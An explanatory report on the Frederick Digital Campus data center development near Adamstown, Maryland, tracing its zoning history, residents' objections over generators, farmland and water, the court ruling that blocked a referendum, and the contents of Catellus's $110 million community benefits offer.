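# The $110 million community benefits offer for the Frederick Digital Campus in Maryland

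## What is the Frederick Digital Campus, and how was it approved?

On 1 September 2026, Jessica Fitzwater, the county executive (the elected head of government) of Frederick County, Maryland, announced that the developer Catellus would fund $110 million of community benefits tied to the Frederick Digital Campus, a large data center development near Adamstown. The county called this an agreement in its notice, which Frederick Pulse carried as *County Executive Announces $110 Million Community Benefit Agreement* (2026), but Catellus had only applied for one, and residents had until 10 September to comment. Fitzwater rejected the application on 14 September and extended a pause on new data center applications to 1 July 2027, as Frederick Pulse reported in *County Executive Rejects Community Benefits Agreement* (2026). The technology site Tom's Hardware brought the offer to a wide audience that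 same day in *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package*, so many people may know about the offer but not its rejection.

The campus covers about 2,100 acres, roughly an hour northwest of Washington. Most earlier reports call it Quantum Frederick, and county planners call it the Catellus campus. The land is still known as Eastalco, after the aluminum plant that stood there.

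### What a data center campus needs

A data center is a building that houses computers, data storage and networking equipment, and the power and cooling systems that keep them running. A data center campus has many of these buildings on one site. A master developer prepares the land, roads and utilities, then sells or leases plots to companies that build the data centers. Those companies either use the computers themselves or rent the space to others. The largest facilities, which serve cloud and internet companies, are called "hyperscale."

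Artificial intelligence has increased demand for data centers because training and running AI models takes large numbers of power-hungry chips. The Frederick County Data Centers Workgroup (2024), a panel Fitzwater appointed to advise on the industry, named AI as a driver of growth and cited a January 2023 projection by the consulting firm McKinsey that the power demand of American data centers would more than double between 2022 and 2030. Kelly Schulz, who heads the Maryland Tech Council, a trade association, says demand from ordinary computing is also rising. The workgroup also noted that data center companies like to build close to one another, which made Frederick a likely choice because Loudoun County, Virginia, one of the densest clusters of data centers anywhere, is just across the Potomac River.

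Data centers mainly need electricity. According to the workgroup, a data center uses 10 to 50 times as much energy per unit of floor space as a typical office building. Nearly all of that energy becomes heat, which most operators remove by evaporating water, though the industry is moving toward liquid cooling.

Estimates of how much water this takes vary. The workgroup put the average data center at 1 million to 5 million gallons a day, which looks too high for an average. Olivia Borgula reported for Capital News Service in June 2026 that a medium-sized center uses up to 110 million gallons a year, or about 300,000 gallons a day, and that larger ones use up to 5 million gallons a day. Plans at Frederick are closer to the lower figure. Rowan Digital Infrastructure, one of the companies building there, allotted 440,000 gallons of cooling water a day to its first site, 40 percent of the 1.1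 million gallons a day that the county allowed the campus in its first phase.

Each building also needs backup power, normally from diesel generators, to keep the computers running when the grid fails. The site has to be large and within reach of high-voltage lines, water and sewer mains, and long-distance fiber-optic cable. Few places in a mostly rural county have all of this.

### From smelter to campus

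Alcoa produced aluminum at its Eastalco smelter from 1969 to 2005 and permanently closed the plant in 2010. The smelter once produced 8 percent of the country's aluminum. It left pollution, including cyanide and fluoride in the groundwater, and the state classes the site as a brownfield, meaning land that is harder to reuse because of known or suspected contamination. In 2018, a year after the plant's demolition, the state issued a letter that required no further cleanup but restricted uses such as housing and schools. According to the Maryland Department of the Environment's *Frederick Data Center Sampling/Reports*, the property is not a federal Superfund site, and the legal covenant governing the old contamination covers only part of the property.

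Frederick County had a large tract of land, zoned industrial since the 1960s, where nobody could build homes. The county's 2019 master plan described the area as its largest concentration of undeveloped industrial land. Two years later the land had a new owner. The county's *Critical Digital Infrastructure Overlay Zone* (2025), the planning document behind the later zoning decisions, identifies the buyer of the 2,122 acres as Quantum Maryland, LLC. The data center developer Quantum Loophole and TPG Real Estate were behind the purchase, according to *Quantum Frederick, Frederick County, MD*, by the environmental group Nature Forward. They planned to supply land, power and water to data center companies and to connect the site to Northern Virginia with a 40-mile fiber line.

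Both the state and the county adopted policies that helped the plan. Maryland had recently exempted data center equipment from its sales and use tax for up to ten years, and Maryland Commerce, the state's business development agency, said its staff had worked to "bring this project home." (Kelly Schulz, the commerce secretary at the time, later sat on the county's workgroup and now speaks for the Tech Council.) In February 2022 the county council took up *Bill No. 22-05* (2022), which added data centers to the uses in the zoning code under the name "critical digital infrastructure." After that, a company could propose one on industrial land anywhere in the county.

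By March 2024 the project had also passed the county's test of whether public facilities such as roads and water could support it. That approval covered 17.4 million square feet of data center space and about 820,000 square feet of offices. Later that year Quantum Loophole left the project after a legal dispute with its partner, and Catellus took over as master developer. Quantum Maryland remained the landowner. Catellus still advertises the 17.4 million square feet, along with 2.4 gigawatts of power, in *Hyperscale Data Center Campus*. Nature Forward says that load exceeds the combined average electricity demand of Montgomery and Prince George's counties, the two big Maryland suburbs of Washington.

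### The dispute over diesel generators

In May 2022, Aligned Data Centers became the first data center company to commit to the site when it signed an agreement to buy land there. It proposed 168 diesel generators for backup power, but state law complicated this plan. Maryland counties control zoning, but the Public Service Commission, a state agency, regulates electricity. At that time, the law treated a diesel generator of more than 2 megawatts as a generating station, and building one required a Certificate of Public Convenience and Necessity from the commission, which meant a long review.

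Aligned asked for an exemption, arguing that the commission should consider each generator separately rather than treat all 168 as a single power station. The commission refused, and in October 2023 Aligned announced that it would not go ahead.

In 2024, Governor Wes Moore signed the Critical Infrastructure Streamlining Act, which The Banner (2025) described as a response to Aligned's departure. The act exempted backup generators at data centers from the certificate requirement, and it also benefited hospitals. Aligned returned before the end of the year.

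Under the act, the generators still needed a state air permit from the Department of the Environment, but an air permit covers less than a certificate of public need. In 2025 the department approved 172 generators, four more than Aligned had originally wanted.

### What the workgroup recommended

While Aligned was leaving, the county was working out what rules it wanted. Fitzwater had created the Data Centers Workgroup in June 2023 and paused individual rezonings for data centers in the meantime to keep the industry from spreading piecemeal. The workgroup's 11 members came from business, farming, organized labor, local government and environmental groups, and they reported on 1 March 2024.

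Their main proposal was a "floating zone," a set of conditions that the council could apply to a particular piece of industrial land at the owner's request, after public hearings. They identified three parts of the southern county that could qualify: Adamstown, Brunswick and Urbana. They wanted no data centers in areas that the county had marked out for preserving farmland, and they urged the council to consider an overall cap, without suggesting a number. They also recommended setbacks, a noise limit of 55 decibels at the property line, outside monitoring, and cooling with non-potable water where possible.

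The group could not agree on whether the county should tax the equipment inside data centers, which accounts for much of their value. It did recommend that the county require a community benefits agreement as part of site plan approval, when planners approve the layout of a particular building. One member, Faith Klareich, who chaired the county's Sustainability Commission, dissented on both subjects. She wrote that without some form of tax, the county would have little leverage over how cleanly the industry operated.

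### The overlay zone

In May 2025 Fitzwater and the council announced that they would confine data centers to the area around the Eastalco site, on less than 1 percent of the county's land. Instead of the floating zone, the county used an overlay zone, which is a mapped area where extra rules apply on top of the ordinary zoning. Owners may build data centers only on land that is both inside the overlay and zoned industrial.

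The council acted in two steps. In September 2025 it voted 5 to 2 to pass Bill 25-09, which created the overlay as a legal category but did not set its boundaries. WFMD's *Frederick County Council Approves Data Centers Overlay Bill* lists council president Brad Young, Kavonté Duckett, Mason Carter, M.C. Keegan-Ayer and Renee Knapp in favor. Steve McKay and Jerry Donald voted against. Donald, whose district includes Adamstown, told his colleagues that his constituents did not want data centers.

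The boundaries were the contentious part. Fitzwater's draft map of July 2025 covered 2,566 acres but left the farmland inside it under agricultural zoning, so each owner would have had to request industrial zoning later, and the council could have refused. The Planning Commission, the appointed body that advises the council, recommended a version that changed the planned land use on only about 22 acres. The council adopted a map that covers 2,615 acres, changes the planned use of about 1,007 acres, and immediately rezones 832 acres from agricultural to industrial.

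The council approved this map on 23 December 2025, again by 5 to 2, according to WTOP's *Frederick County Council approves proposal that could lead to more data centers* (2025). Members signed the resulting Ordinance 26-01-001 on 20 January 2026 (Frederick County Council minutes, 2026), so some accounts date the decision to January.

To accommodate the overlay, the council also removed about 1,050 acres from the county's Priority Preservation Area, the farmland it most wants to keep, and voted to remove a similar amount from a state-backed preservation area, subject to state approval. This seems inconsistent with the workgroup's advice, since the overlay contains no priority farmland only because the council redrew the farmland map at the same time. The League of Women Voters of Frederick County objected on this ground in its *LWVFC Statement on Frederick County Data Center Development* (2026),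 counting about 800 acres of prime agricultural land inside the overlay. The county argued that growth areas and preservation areas serve different goals, so land should not belong to both.

The council reversed its position on Windridge, a 222-acre farm tract beside the old smelter land. In May 2023 it refused to zone the property for industrial use, partly on the grounds that the neighborhood had seen only "paper change," such as a new owner and new regulations, and no physical change. By December 2025 construction was under way next door, and the council gave Windridge General Industrial zoning along with the rest.

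### Land approved before the ordinance, and land it added

Data centers were already allowed in Adamstown before the county council voted on any overlay. By then, the county had approved a preliminary subdivision plan for 1,312 acres of the campus and numerous site plans within it. The ordinance allowed growth beyond that area.

| Land | Acres | Before the ordinance | After the ordinance |
|---|---|---|---|
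| Campus core with preliminary plan approval | 1,312 | Industrial zoning, with construction under way | No change |
| Farmland that the council rezoned | 832 | Agricultural zoning | Industrial zoning, most of it open to data centers |
| Other farmland inside the overlay | 384 | Agricultural zoning | Still agricultural; a data center needs a further council vote |
| Whole overlay | 2,615 | No overlay | 0.61 percent of the county |

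The rows do not add up to the total because some of the rezoned farmland lies in buffer strips outside the overlay and because the overlay includes other land that was already industrial.

Published descriptions of the expansion differ because they use different baselines. WTOP wrote that the plan would double the campus, which is right if the baseline is the 1,312 acres with approved plans. Nature Forward and Borgula put the addition at about 1,000 acres, which is roughly right when counting from all the land around Eastalco that the county had already set aside for industry. Elsewhere in the county, the ordinance closed industrial land to data centers where companies could previously have proposed them.

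Residents who campaigned for a referendum directed their petition at the ordinance, not at the plans the county had approved earlier. Fitzwater defended the $110 million package as a way to reduce the impact of "already approved data center development," an argument that only makes sense if much of the campus would be built whatever the county did next.

### Who is building, and how far they have got

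Rowan won approval for its first site plan on 10 January 2024, almost two years before the overlay vote. The company announced the decision in *Bauxite Data Center in Frederick, Maryland Receives Site Development Plan Approval* (2024), which lists the project at 777,151 square feet. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, is the site's user and plans four buildings there on 151 acres, with a combined power demand of 300 megawatts. Rowan has two more sites on the campus, with seven buildings between them.

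Aligned has a 75-acre plot and plans four buildings that would draw 260 megawatts. It broke ground on the first in February 2025 and started the second that October.

As of June 2026, none of these data centers was operating, although Aligned, Rowan and Amazon had all begun construction. Aligned and Amazon have announced loads totaling 560 megawatts, less than a quarter of the 2,400 megawatts the master developer envisions, so even the approved part of the campus is at an early stage. In October 2026, Willis (2026), in *How data centers came to dominate politics in Maryland's purplest county*, described Frederick County as home to Maryland's only large-scale data center development.

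### What a community benefits agreement is

A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises money, facilities or limits on a project to the people or government of the place where it builds. In the classic form, the other party is a coalition of neighborhood groups, unions and congregations, which promises in return to support the project or at least not to fight it. In other cases, the developer signs with a city or county, which may control a permit or zoning decision the developer wants. The choice of signatory affects who can enforce the promises, because normally only a party to the contract can take the developer to court over it. *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) analyzes eight such agreements that data center developers have signed.

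Frederick County chose the governmental form of community benefits agreement. In the preamble to *Bill No. 25-09* (2025), the council said it intended applicants to pay to preserve five acres elsewhere for every acre of farmland rezoned for data centers, through a community benefits agreement "negotiated with the County Executive." Fitzwater then held two public listening sessions in February 2026, one in the city of Frederick and one near Adamstown, to ask what residents would want from the industry. *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026), from the Maryland Association of Counties' publication Conduit Street, traces the September package to those sessions and the workgroup's report.

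The workgroup had wanted the county to settle benefits during site plan approval, while a developer was still waiting for permission to build. The listening sessions instead came two years after Rowan's first approval and six weeks after the council had voted for the larger map, when the county had already given up much of what it could have bargained with. Catellus still lacked assurance that the rules would not change again. In September, it applied for a development rights and responsibilities agreement, a contract under Maryland law that keeps a local government's development rules the same for one project over a set period.

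## Why did residents oppose the campus, and why was there no public vote?

Opposition to the campus had been growing for years before Catellus made its offer. In mid-December 2025, when the county council heard comments on the overlay map, more than 70 people spoke at a meeting that ran past midnight. About 70 percent of them opposed the expansion, according to Borgula's *A new data center alley rising west of Baltimore*. Some objections were about problems residents could already see, such as mud on the roads. Others were predictions, since none of the data centers had opened.

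### Diesel generators near homes and a school

Amazon's backup generators drew the most detailed objections. In October 2024 the company asked the state for permission to install 99 diesel generators at its four-building site on Digital Drive. About 100 residents attended a public meeting on the draft permit at Carroll Manor Elementary School in Adamstown in December 2025. The Maryland Department of the Environment approved the generators on 25 March 2026 and replied to residents in its *Final Determination Concerning a Permit-to-Construct Application* (2026).

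Many residents thought the generators were in the wrong place. Published distances vary because they refer to different things. WMAR, a Baltimore television station, reported that Amazon's generators would stand within 500 to 1,000 feet of two residential neighborhoods. Borgula wrote that the overlay allows a data center about 900 feet from an elementary school. Stimpson (2026) wrote in *How One Maryland Community Is Fighting Data Centers and Defending Democracy* that the map allows data centers 500 feet from homes, nursing homes and schools. The department replied that it has no say over location, which is a county zoning matter.

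It did have a say over emissions. Diesel exhaust contains fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone at ground level. The federal government still classifies Frederick County as out of compliance with ozone standards, so a site there that emits 25 tons or more of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a "major source" of pollution and faces much stricter requirements. Amazon accepted limits on fuel and operation that keep its site just below that threshold. The permit allows the generators to run only in emergencies and for testing and maintenance, which addresses a common fear that Amazon would use them as its everyday power supply.

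One resident pointed out that the equipment that removes nitrogen oxides takes 15 to 20 minutes to warm up, which is longer than many tests last. The department agreed that the exhaust goes untreated until the equipment reaches 572 degrees Fahrenheit. Amazon says most of its testing will be six-minute runs every two weeks, so those tests will probably release untreated nitrogen oxides. To account for this, the permit sets separate annual fuel limits of 130,672 gallons burned without the controls and 421,483 gallons burned with them. The particle filters on the 92 largest generators work from the start.

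The department's best evidence that Amazon will stay under the cap is the record of six comparable Amazon sites in Virginia. Each emitted between 2 and 22 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from 2022 to 2024, even though most of their generators lack the controls that Maryland requires. Long outages also look unlikely, because the power line that will serve the Frederick site failed only once between 2019 and 2024, for less than a minute.

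However, an annual total is a poor guide to air quality at the school on a day when many generators are running. Residents asked how polluted the air would be on such a day, but the department had not calculated it, because the law does not require air quality modeling for a site below the major-source threshold. The department also does not add up emissions from unrelated sites when it reviews a permit. It estimates that Amazon's 99 generators and the 172 that the state approved for Aligned could together emit 50 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That is about 1.5 percent of the county's total in 2020, but twice the threshold that each company stays under separately. Amazon has also applied to build another facility in Frederick, according to the state's announcement, *Maryland Department of Environment Approves Air Permit for Frederick Data Center* (2026). If regulators decide that it belongs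 to the same source as the first, the two will have to meet the major-source rules together.

Residents got less of an answer on noise. Amazon expects to test its generators between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., and some residents asked the state to ban testing during school hours. The department said it had no power to set testing times and referred noise complaints to the county sheriff. Amazon plans to use mufflers and sound-dampening enclosures, and its December 2023 noise study predicted that the site would comply with county rules during tests and outages. The cooling equipment also makes noise, and it runs day and night.

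### Electricity bills

Residents also feared that they would pay for the power lines that data centers need. Frederick County's *Data Centers Workgroup* (2023) includes a public comment about PJM, the regional grid operator, which had just proposed $5 billion of projects to deliver 7,500 megawatts to data centers in Virginia and Maryland. *Frederick County Residents Gather an Impressive 21,029 Valid Signatures*, from the climate campaign group CCAN Action Fund, also argues that data center growth makes rising utility costs worse.

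The industry replies that Maryland has already dealt with this. The Maryland Tech Council's *Myths Facts* cites the Next Generation Energy Act of 2025, which requires special electricity rates for data centers so that they pay for new infrastructure. *Myths Facts* also says that households in Northern Virginia pay about 10 percent less than the national average for transmission because large users cover much of the cost.

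This is a reasonable answer about power lines inside Maryland. It is weaker on lines that serve data centers in Virginia, which Maryland's rates do not cover. It also does not settle whether extra demand will raise the price of the electricity itself. Nobody could yet measure the Frederick campus's effect on bills.

### Farmland

The council's decision to rezone farmland drew opposition from people who did not particularly object to data centers on the old smelter land. The county Farm Bureau backed the petition against the ordinance. In a letter published by Frederick County, one resident warned that including land under preservation easements would encourage other owners of preserved farms to sue for the right to develop. Another resident asked the council to cap the zone at 0.5 percent of the county's land, roughly the size of the existing campus.

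The county replied that the overlay protected far more land than it gave up. Before the change, companies could propose data centers on about 5,000 acres of industrial land across the county, according to *Counties scramble to respond to data centers, setting moratoriums, a ban* (Nachman, 2026). The overlay roughly halved that total but opened more of Adamstown to data centers.

Supporters such as Staiger, in *Vote to Expand the CDI Overlay* (2025), also cited a promise to preserve five acres for every acre developed. But that promise depended on a community benefits agreement that did not yet exist, so nobody had agreed to pay for the preserved land when the council voted for the map.

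### Contaminated soil and dust

In wet weather, mud from the construction site covers the roads around Adamstown. Steve Black, a local farmer who helped lead the campaign against the ordinance, asked how anyone could know whether trucks were carrying contaminated dirt from the old smelter.

Whether the dirt is contaminated depends on which plot it comes from. The Maryland Department of the Environment says only one of Rowan's three sites, Bauxite III, lies within the plant's former operating area, and that Aligned is cleaning up its plot under a state program. Amazon's site is outside the contaminated area. Developers must hold contaminated water in tanks and treat it or truck it away, but they may spray water on the ground to control dust if tests find no contamination at levels that threaten health. The department also says the arsenic and chromium in soil samples are below the levels it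 considers risky for homes.

The state had much less information about dust. Rowan has supplied air monitoring data for Bauxite III, but the department told residents in March 2026 that it had taken no dust samples of its own and had done no dust analysis. Black's question therefore remains partly unanswered, though the lack of state testing does not mean the dust is dangerous.

The developers' record also gave residents reason to doubt assurances. In April 2024, crews drilling for the campus's fiber line released drilling fluid into streams, and Nature Forward says they neither reported the leaks nor stopped work. The group counts at least 67 other state inspections that found violations or problems needing correction. Most of these concern construction practices such as sediment control, not pollution left by the smelter.

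### Water

Some residents worried that the campus would drain the groundwater. Amazon says it needs no new wells, because the county will supply its site from the New Design treatment plant under an existing permit. The county also plans to supply the campus with treated wastewater, and Catellus's September offer included a plan to cut drinking water use.

Regional supply in summer is a more serious concern. Borgula cites a March 2026 report by the Interstate Commission on the Potomac River Basin, which found that data centers account for a small share of the Washington area's evaporative water losses over a full year but up to 12 percent in the hottest months. Those figures include data centers in Northern Virginia, and Frederick would add to the combined strain.

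Kevin Sellner, an aquatic ecologist at Hood College in Frederick, told Borgula that some facilities that reuse cooling water discharge it as salty wastewater, which smaller rural treatment plants may not be able to handle.

### The case for the campus

Supporters mostly argued that the campus would bring in money and that the alternative was data centers scattered around the county. A December 2025 study by the consulting firm HR&A Advisors estimated that the campus would support more than 8,000 jobs in each year of construction and bring in $215 million a year in tax revenue, about a fifth of the county's budget.

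The campus had already generated more than $50 million in recordation tax, a charge on recording property transactions, according to *Frederick County Pauses New Data Center Development* (Gibson, 2026). Kelly Schulz of the Maryland Tech Council said revenue from the land purchase had helped the county pay for free buses and farmland preservation.

Brad Young, the council president, told Nachman that he wanted to confine data centers to one area, regulate them strictly and tax them heavily, which would ease the burden on homeowners. Conduit Street's *Judge Quashes Frederick Data Center Referendum Petition* similarly reports that county officials had studied Loudoun County and wanted to prevent sprawl and set environmental standards before large-scale building began.

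Some opponents also wanted a share of the benefits. An Adamstown petition, *Data Center Environmental Regulations Enforcement*, called for strict limits on noise and generators, compensation for any fall in property values, and a new community center.

### The petition for a referendum

Under the county charter, Frederick's local constitution, voters can force a referendum on a law if 7 percent of registered voters sign a petition. Elizabeth Bauer, a retired human resources director, founded the Frederick County Data Center Referendum Committee in January 2026 to seek a referendum on Ordinance 26-01-001, which contained the overlay map.

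The committee submitted its petition form to the county's election director on 21 January, the day after the council enacted the ordinance. Two days later she approved it for "form only" and warned that, according to the county attorney, the ordinance was not open to a referendum. Volunteers therefore began collecting signatures without knowing whether a vote was legally possible.

They had about two months, in a snowy winter. By late January the committee had 275 volunteers, according to *Frederick County Approves Petition for Data Center Referendum* (Key, 2026). The volunteers went door to door and set up tables in places such as coffee shops and a comic book store. The campaign's supporters ranged from the Farm Bureau to the local Democratic Socialists.

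On 19 March the committee delivered three boxes of petitions. Fox 5 DC's *Frederick County data center fight heads toward referendum* reported 22,169 signatures, while the court that later heard the case gave 24,053. The reason for the difference is unclear. The election director found 21,029 valid signatures, well above the 15,611 required, and certified the question for the November ballot on 3 April.

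A majority vote against the ordinance would have undone the expansion but not the county's earlier approvals.

### Why the courts blocked the vote

Seven companies and four Frederick County voters challenged the certification in five cases, which the Circuit Court for Frederick County combined. The companies included Quantum Maryland, which owns the campus land; three Rowan companies; and Windridge Properties, whose farm tract the council had just rezoned. Judge James Bonifant ruled for the challengers on 21 June 2026.

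The judge's main reason, given in the Circuit Court for Frederick County's *Opinion and Order* (2026), was that the ordinance was not a "law" as the charter's referendum clause uses the word. The clause lists four kinds of law that voters cannot challenge, including taxes and council district boundaries, but not zoning. The committee argued that the list was complete, so zoning was open to a vote. The companies argued that the council had never passed the ordinance as a law. The council had skipped the usual process for bills and acted under Maryland's Land Use Article, the state law on planning and zoning.

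Bonifant found both readings reasonable, so he looked at the rest of the charter and how it came about. He concluded that the charter gives the council separate powers to make local laws and to make zoning decisions under the state's land use rules. He then reviewed a recording of a December 2011 meeting of the board that drafted the charter, in which members noted that other counties expressly exempt zoning from referendums. They decided against an exemption because people could already appeal zoning decisions in other ways, and because they did not want the public to think that land use rules were changing. Bonifant took this as proof that the drafters meant to keep zoning off the ballot.

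The recording is strong evidence of what the drafters wanted. But voters approved the charter's text in 2012, and the drafters had deliberately left a zoning exception out of that text, so it is understandable that the committee thought it had a case.

Bonifant also found a fault in the petition. The charter requires every petition to carry the "full and accurate text" of the law. The committee had included the ordinance's wording in smaller type and printed its two maps in black and white. The original zoning map used ten colors to mark zones, but in the copies the zones were indistinguishable and the street names were illegible. Since the maps determined where companies could build, he ruled that signers could not make an informed judgment without readable copies. He dismissed complaints about the scripts that volunteers had used, and said the committee's leaders had worked diligently to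 follow the rules.

A future campaign could avoid the printing problem by using color maps. The zoning ruling is a much bigger obstacle because it bars a referendum on this kind of ordinance, however well a committee prepares its petition.

The committee appealed. The Supreme Court of Maryland, the state's highest court, heard the case on 30 June and upheld Bonifant's judgment the same day. In its two-page order, *In the Matter of Frederick County Data Center Referendum Committee* (2026), the court said it would give its reasons in a later opinion. It does not appear to have published that opinion by early December 2026, so it is still unclear whether the justices agreed with both of Bonifant's reasons or thought one of them was enough.

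### The June primaries

Maryland held its primary elections on 23 June, between the two rulings. In Frederick County, Young finished third of four candidates in the Democratic primary for two countywide council seats, so he missed the November ballot. Tiffany Grant, a newcomer who had opposed the rezoning because of the loss of farmland, won the most votes. In the district that includes Adamstown, Louisa Conklin beat Jenn Alcorn, who had Fitzwater's support. Conklin had promised to try to reverse the overlay expansion and said she ran because of the issue.

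WTOP's *Data center frustrations cause upheaval in Maryland county primaries* (2026) reports that observers blamed Young's defeat on data centers. They included Rick Weldon, president of the county's Chamber of Commerce, and Kai Hagen, a former council member who opposes the campus and described Young as the "face" of the expansion. Young lost even though a political action committee called Momentum Maryland had spent more than $43,000 on mailers for him, Alcorn and Renee Knapp.

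The evidence is strongest for Conklin's race, where the winner campaigned on data centers and the loser agreed that they were "clearly a driving issue." It is weaker for Young's race, because Knapp had also supported the expansion but came second in the same primary and kept her place on the ballot. Hagen's explanation may account for the difference, but nobody appears to have surveyed voters in that race. Voters interviewed by The Banner across the state gave many reasons for their choices, including housing and national politics, and one analyst said discontent with incumbents appeared "just here and there."

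The pattern was clearer in Calvert County, in southern Maryland, where Amazon was considering a site near a nuclear power plant. In April, the county's commissioners voted 3 to 2 against a pause on data centers. The three in the majority, Todd Ireland, Mark Cox and Earl "Buddy" Hance, all lost their Republican primaries. Mike Hart, another Republican commissioner, won his primary with 58 percent of the vote, according to Conduit Street's *Calvert County Commission Primary Election Wrap-Up* (2026). Even there, one of the winning challengers was open to a data center near the plant and had mainly criticized the county's secrecy.

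### The pause on new applications

On 1 July, the day after the Supreme Court's order, Fitzwater told county planners to stop accepting, processing or reviewing applications for data centers and the electrical substations that serve them. The pause was to last until 31 December 2026 to give the county time to consider a state study of the industry's effects, due on 1 September. In a second order, she required developers to register their expected energy use with the Public Service Commission before their projects could move forward in county review.

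Fitzwater had also paused applications in June 2025 while the council worked on the overlay bill, according to WFMD's *Temporary Hold Placed On Data Centers In Frederick County*. Like that pause, the new order did not affect approved projects. Fitzwater told Nachman that the county could not revoke approvals it had already given, so construction on the campus continued.

Weldon thought that Fitzwater was reacting to the primary results. Her office said she acted because the court ruling had ended a long process of setting limits on data centers while many residents still had concerns. The primary and the ruling came a week apart, so it is hard to tell how much each influenced her. Young, who remained on the council until his term ended, opposed the pause because he thought the county had already settled its rules.

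Along with the pause, the county announced more public information sessions and restarted talks on a community benefits agreement for the campus.

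## What did the $110 million package contain?

In the draft it submitted on 1 September 2026, Catellus offered to fund seven local projects, including a school renovation and a fire engine, and to accept limits on the campus itself. Frederick County's *Community Benefit Agreement Feedback* (2026), the web page where officials collected comments, calls this a first draft and says the benefits could change in response to public feedback.

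The county had hoped to announce a deal earlier in the year, but it suspended negotiations while the referendum case was in court. Residents at the February listening sessions had asked for support for schools, community spaces, lower utility costs and workforce training, among other things, and the county passed these requests to Catellus. Catellus also had a legal reason to offer benefits, because a Frederick County Council bill that revised the local rules on development rights and responsibilities agreements (DRRAs) calls for "enhanced public benefits" in them.

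### The seven payments

| Purpose | Amount ($ million) | Running total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Renovations to Carroll Manor Elementary School | 30 | 30 |
| Community center and recreational space | 40 | 70 |
| Workforce training center, career and technical education | 14.5 | 84.5 |
| Farmland preservation | 10.5 | 95 |
| Berms, planting and trails around the campus | 10 | 105 |
| Community solar project | 5 | 110 |
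| Fire engine for the Carroll Manor Volunteer Fire Company | 1 | 111 |

The seven payments add up to $111 million, but the county announced $110 million and does not explain the difference. *Catellus Agreement Would Bring $110 Million in Community Benefits to Adamstown* (Key, 2026) lists the same seven amounts and also gives the total as $110 million. The first six add up to $110 million, so the county may have left out the seventh, the fire engine, or it may have rounded down. Conduit Street reported the total as "more than $110 million."

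The package included $30 million to renovate Carroll Manor Elementary, an existing school in Adamstown where residents had met the previous December to discuss Amazon's generators. The county's list does not match the coverage in Tom's Hardware, which referred to a "$30 million elementary school" in its headline and, citing a report by The Information, to "new schools" in the article. The county does not say whether it already planned to renovate the school. If it did, the benefit would have been public money freed up for other uses, rather than an extra school project.

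Another company, the data center developer Rowan Digital Infrastructure, had already pledged to fund a center for science, technology, engineering and mathematics at the school. Rowan's *How Rowan is Investing in Frederick County* describes the pledge, which was separate from the Catellus offer.

News reports divide the $40 million for recreation differently. Gibson (2026), in *Frederick County Executive Rejected Proposed Deal With Data Center Developer*, lists $30 million for a new park in Adamstown and $10 million for youth recreation. WCBM's *Frederick data center deal promises $110M. What does the developer get?* (2026), a summary of a Baltimore Sun article, also lists $30 million to build Adamstown Regional Park. Gibson's two amounts add up to the county's $40 million, so they are probably the same money. Neither report mentions a community center, though it may have been part of the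 park.

On that reading, at least $76 million would have gone to Adamstown and its surroundings for the school, park, landscaping, solar project and fire engine. The other $35 million was for youth recreation, job training and farmland, which could have benefited people anywhere in the county.

The farmland money is hard to judge because the county does not say how many acres it would protect. Preservation programs usually pay owners to give up the right to build on their land, which costs less than buying it. The council had wanted five acres preserved for every acre rezoned, or 4,160 acres for the 832 acres of farmland it rezoned. Spread over that area, $10.5 million is about $2,500 an acre. But the DRRA covered only the old Eastalco property, and some of the rezoned farmland, such as Windridge, lies outside it, so the payment may never have been meant to pay for all 4,160 acres.

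The $10 million for landscaping would have paid partly for berms, which are banks of earth, here planted with trees, that screen buildings from view and muffle some of their noise. The campus's original developer, Quantum Loophole, had already told City Lifestyle that it would build them. The county's page describes the landscaping as "additional," which suggests more than the existing plans required, but does not specify how much more.

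Community solar is a shared set of panels whose output earns credits on the electricity bills of participating households. The county said the project would lower bills in Adamstown but did not estimate how many homes would take part or how much they would save.

Catellus also made a promise with no dollar figure, to publicly support state legislation that would let Frederick County tax data centers' business personal property, which includes servers and other equipment. The county's workgroup had failed to agree on this tax. Catellus would have risked little by supporting it, because the companies that own the equipment would pay most of the tax and the legislature would still have to pass the bill. Over time, the tax could be worth more to the county than any of the seven payments.

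The list matches what the county heard at its listening sessions more closely than it does the complaints about the campus. The berms would have muffled some of the noise, but nothing on the list addresses diesel generator exhaust or construction dust. The list also omits the compensation for lost property value that an Adamstown petition had requested. Catellus may not have been able to promise much about the generators, since Amazon and Aligned own them and the state regulates their emissions.

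### When the money would have arrived

Neither the county's summary nor Key, Gibson or Conduit Street says when each payment would fall due, who would hold the money or what would trigger its release. These terms affect what the offer was worth. The county could have planned the school work at once if Catellus had to pay for it on signing, but a slowdown in the data center market could have delayed the money for years if Catellus had to pay only as buildings opened. At 3 percent annual inflation, a fixed sum paid after eight years also buys about a fifth less than the same sum paid today.

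No payment under the DRRA could have been due before the agreement took effect. First, the county executive had to accept the application. The Planning Commission then had to find that the agreement fit the county's comprehensive plan, and the council had to hold a hearing and authorize the executive to sign. The deal also depended on a separate change to the campus's approval under the county's public facilities test. Once signed, the agreement would have run for eight years, with a possible extension of up to five years.

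The county told residents that it might have to return funds and pay penalties if it broke the agreement, which suggests that Catellus would pay at least some of the money to the county before the agreement ended.

It is also unclear which company would have owed the money. The county names Catellus as the applicant, while WCBM describes a proposed deal with Quantum Maryland, LLC, the landowner. If Quantum Maryland alone had signed, the county might have had no claim on Catellus unless the contract included a guarantee.

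### A cut in floor area

Catellus offered to build about 3.3 million square feet less than planned, which the county called a reduction of nearly 20 percent. The county did not state the baseline, but it was almost certainly the 17.4 million square feet of data centers that Catellus advertises as already approved, since 3.3 million is 19 percent of that. The campus would still have had room for about 14.1 million square feet.

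The existing approval did not require this reduction. However, the reduction would have lowered the maximum square footage allowed, and the campus was still far below that maximum, with construction under way on only a few plots. It is impossible to know whether Catellus would ever have found buyers for the last 3.3 million square feet.

The amendment to Catellus's public facilities approval would have set the reduced limits on floor area and water, but it would also have benefited the company by letting it move development to different parts of the property. The original approval runs for 14 years, to December 2035, according to the Frederick County Planning Commission's *Quantum Frederick Preliminary Plan* (2021). The county did not say whether the new limits would last beyond that date.

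Floor area is also a poor measure of a data center's effects, because electricity demand, heat and the need for backup generators depend more on the equipment inside. The county's summary includes no limit on power. Catellus advertises 2.4 gigawatts for the campus, or about 138 watts per square foot across the approved 17.4 million square feet. The same load in 14.1 million square feet would be about 170 watts per square foot.

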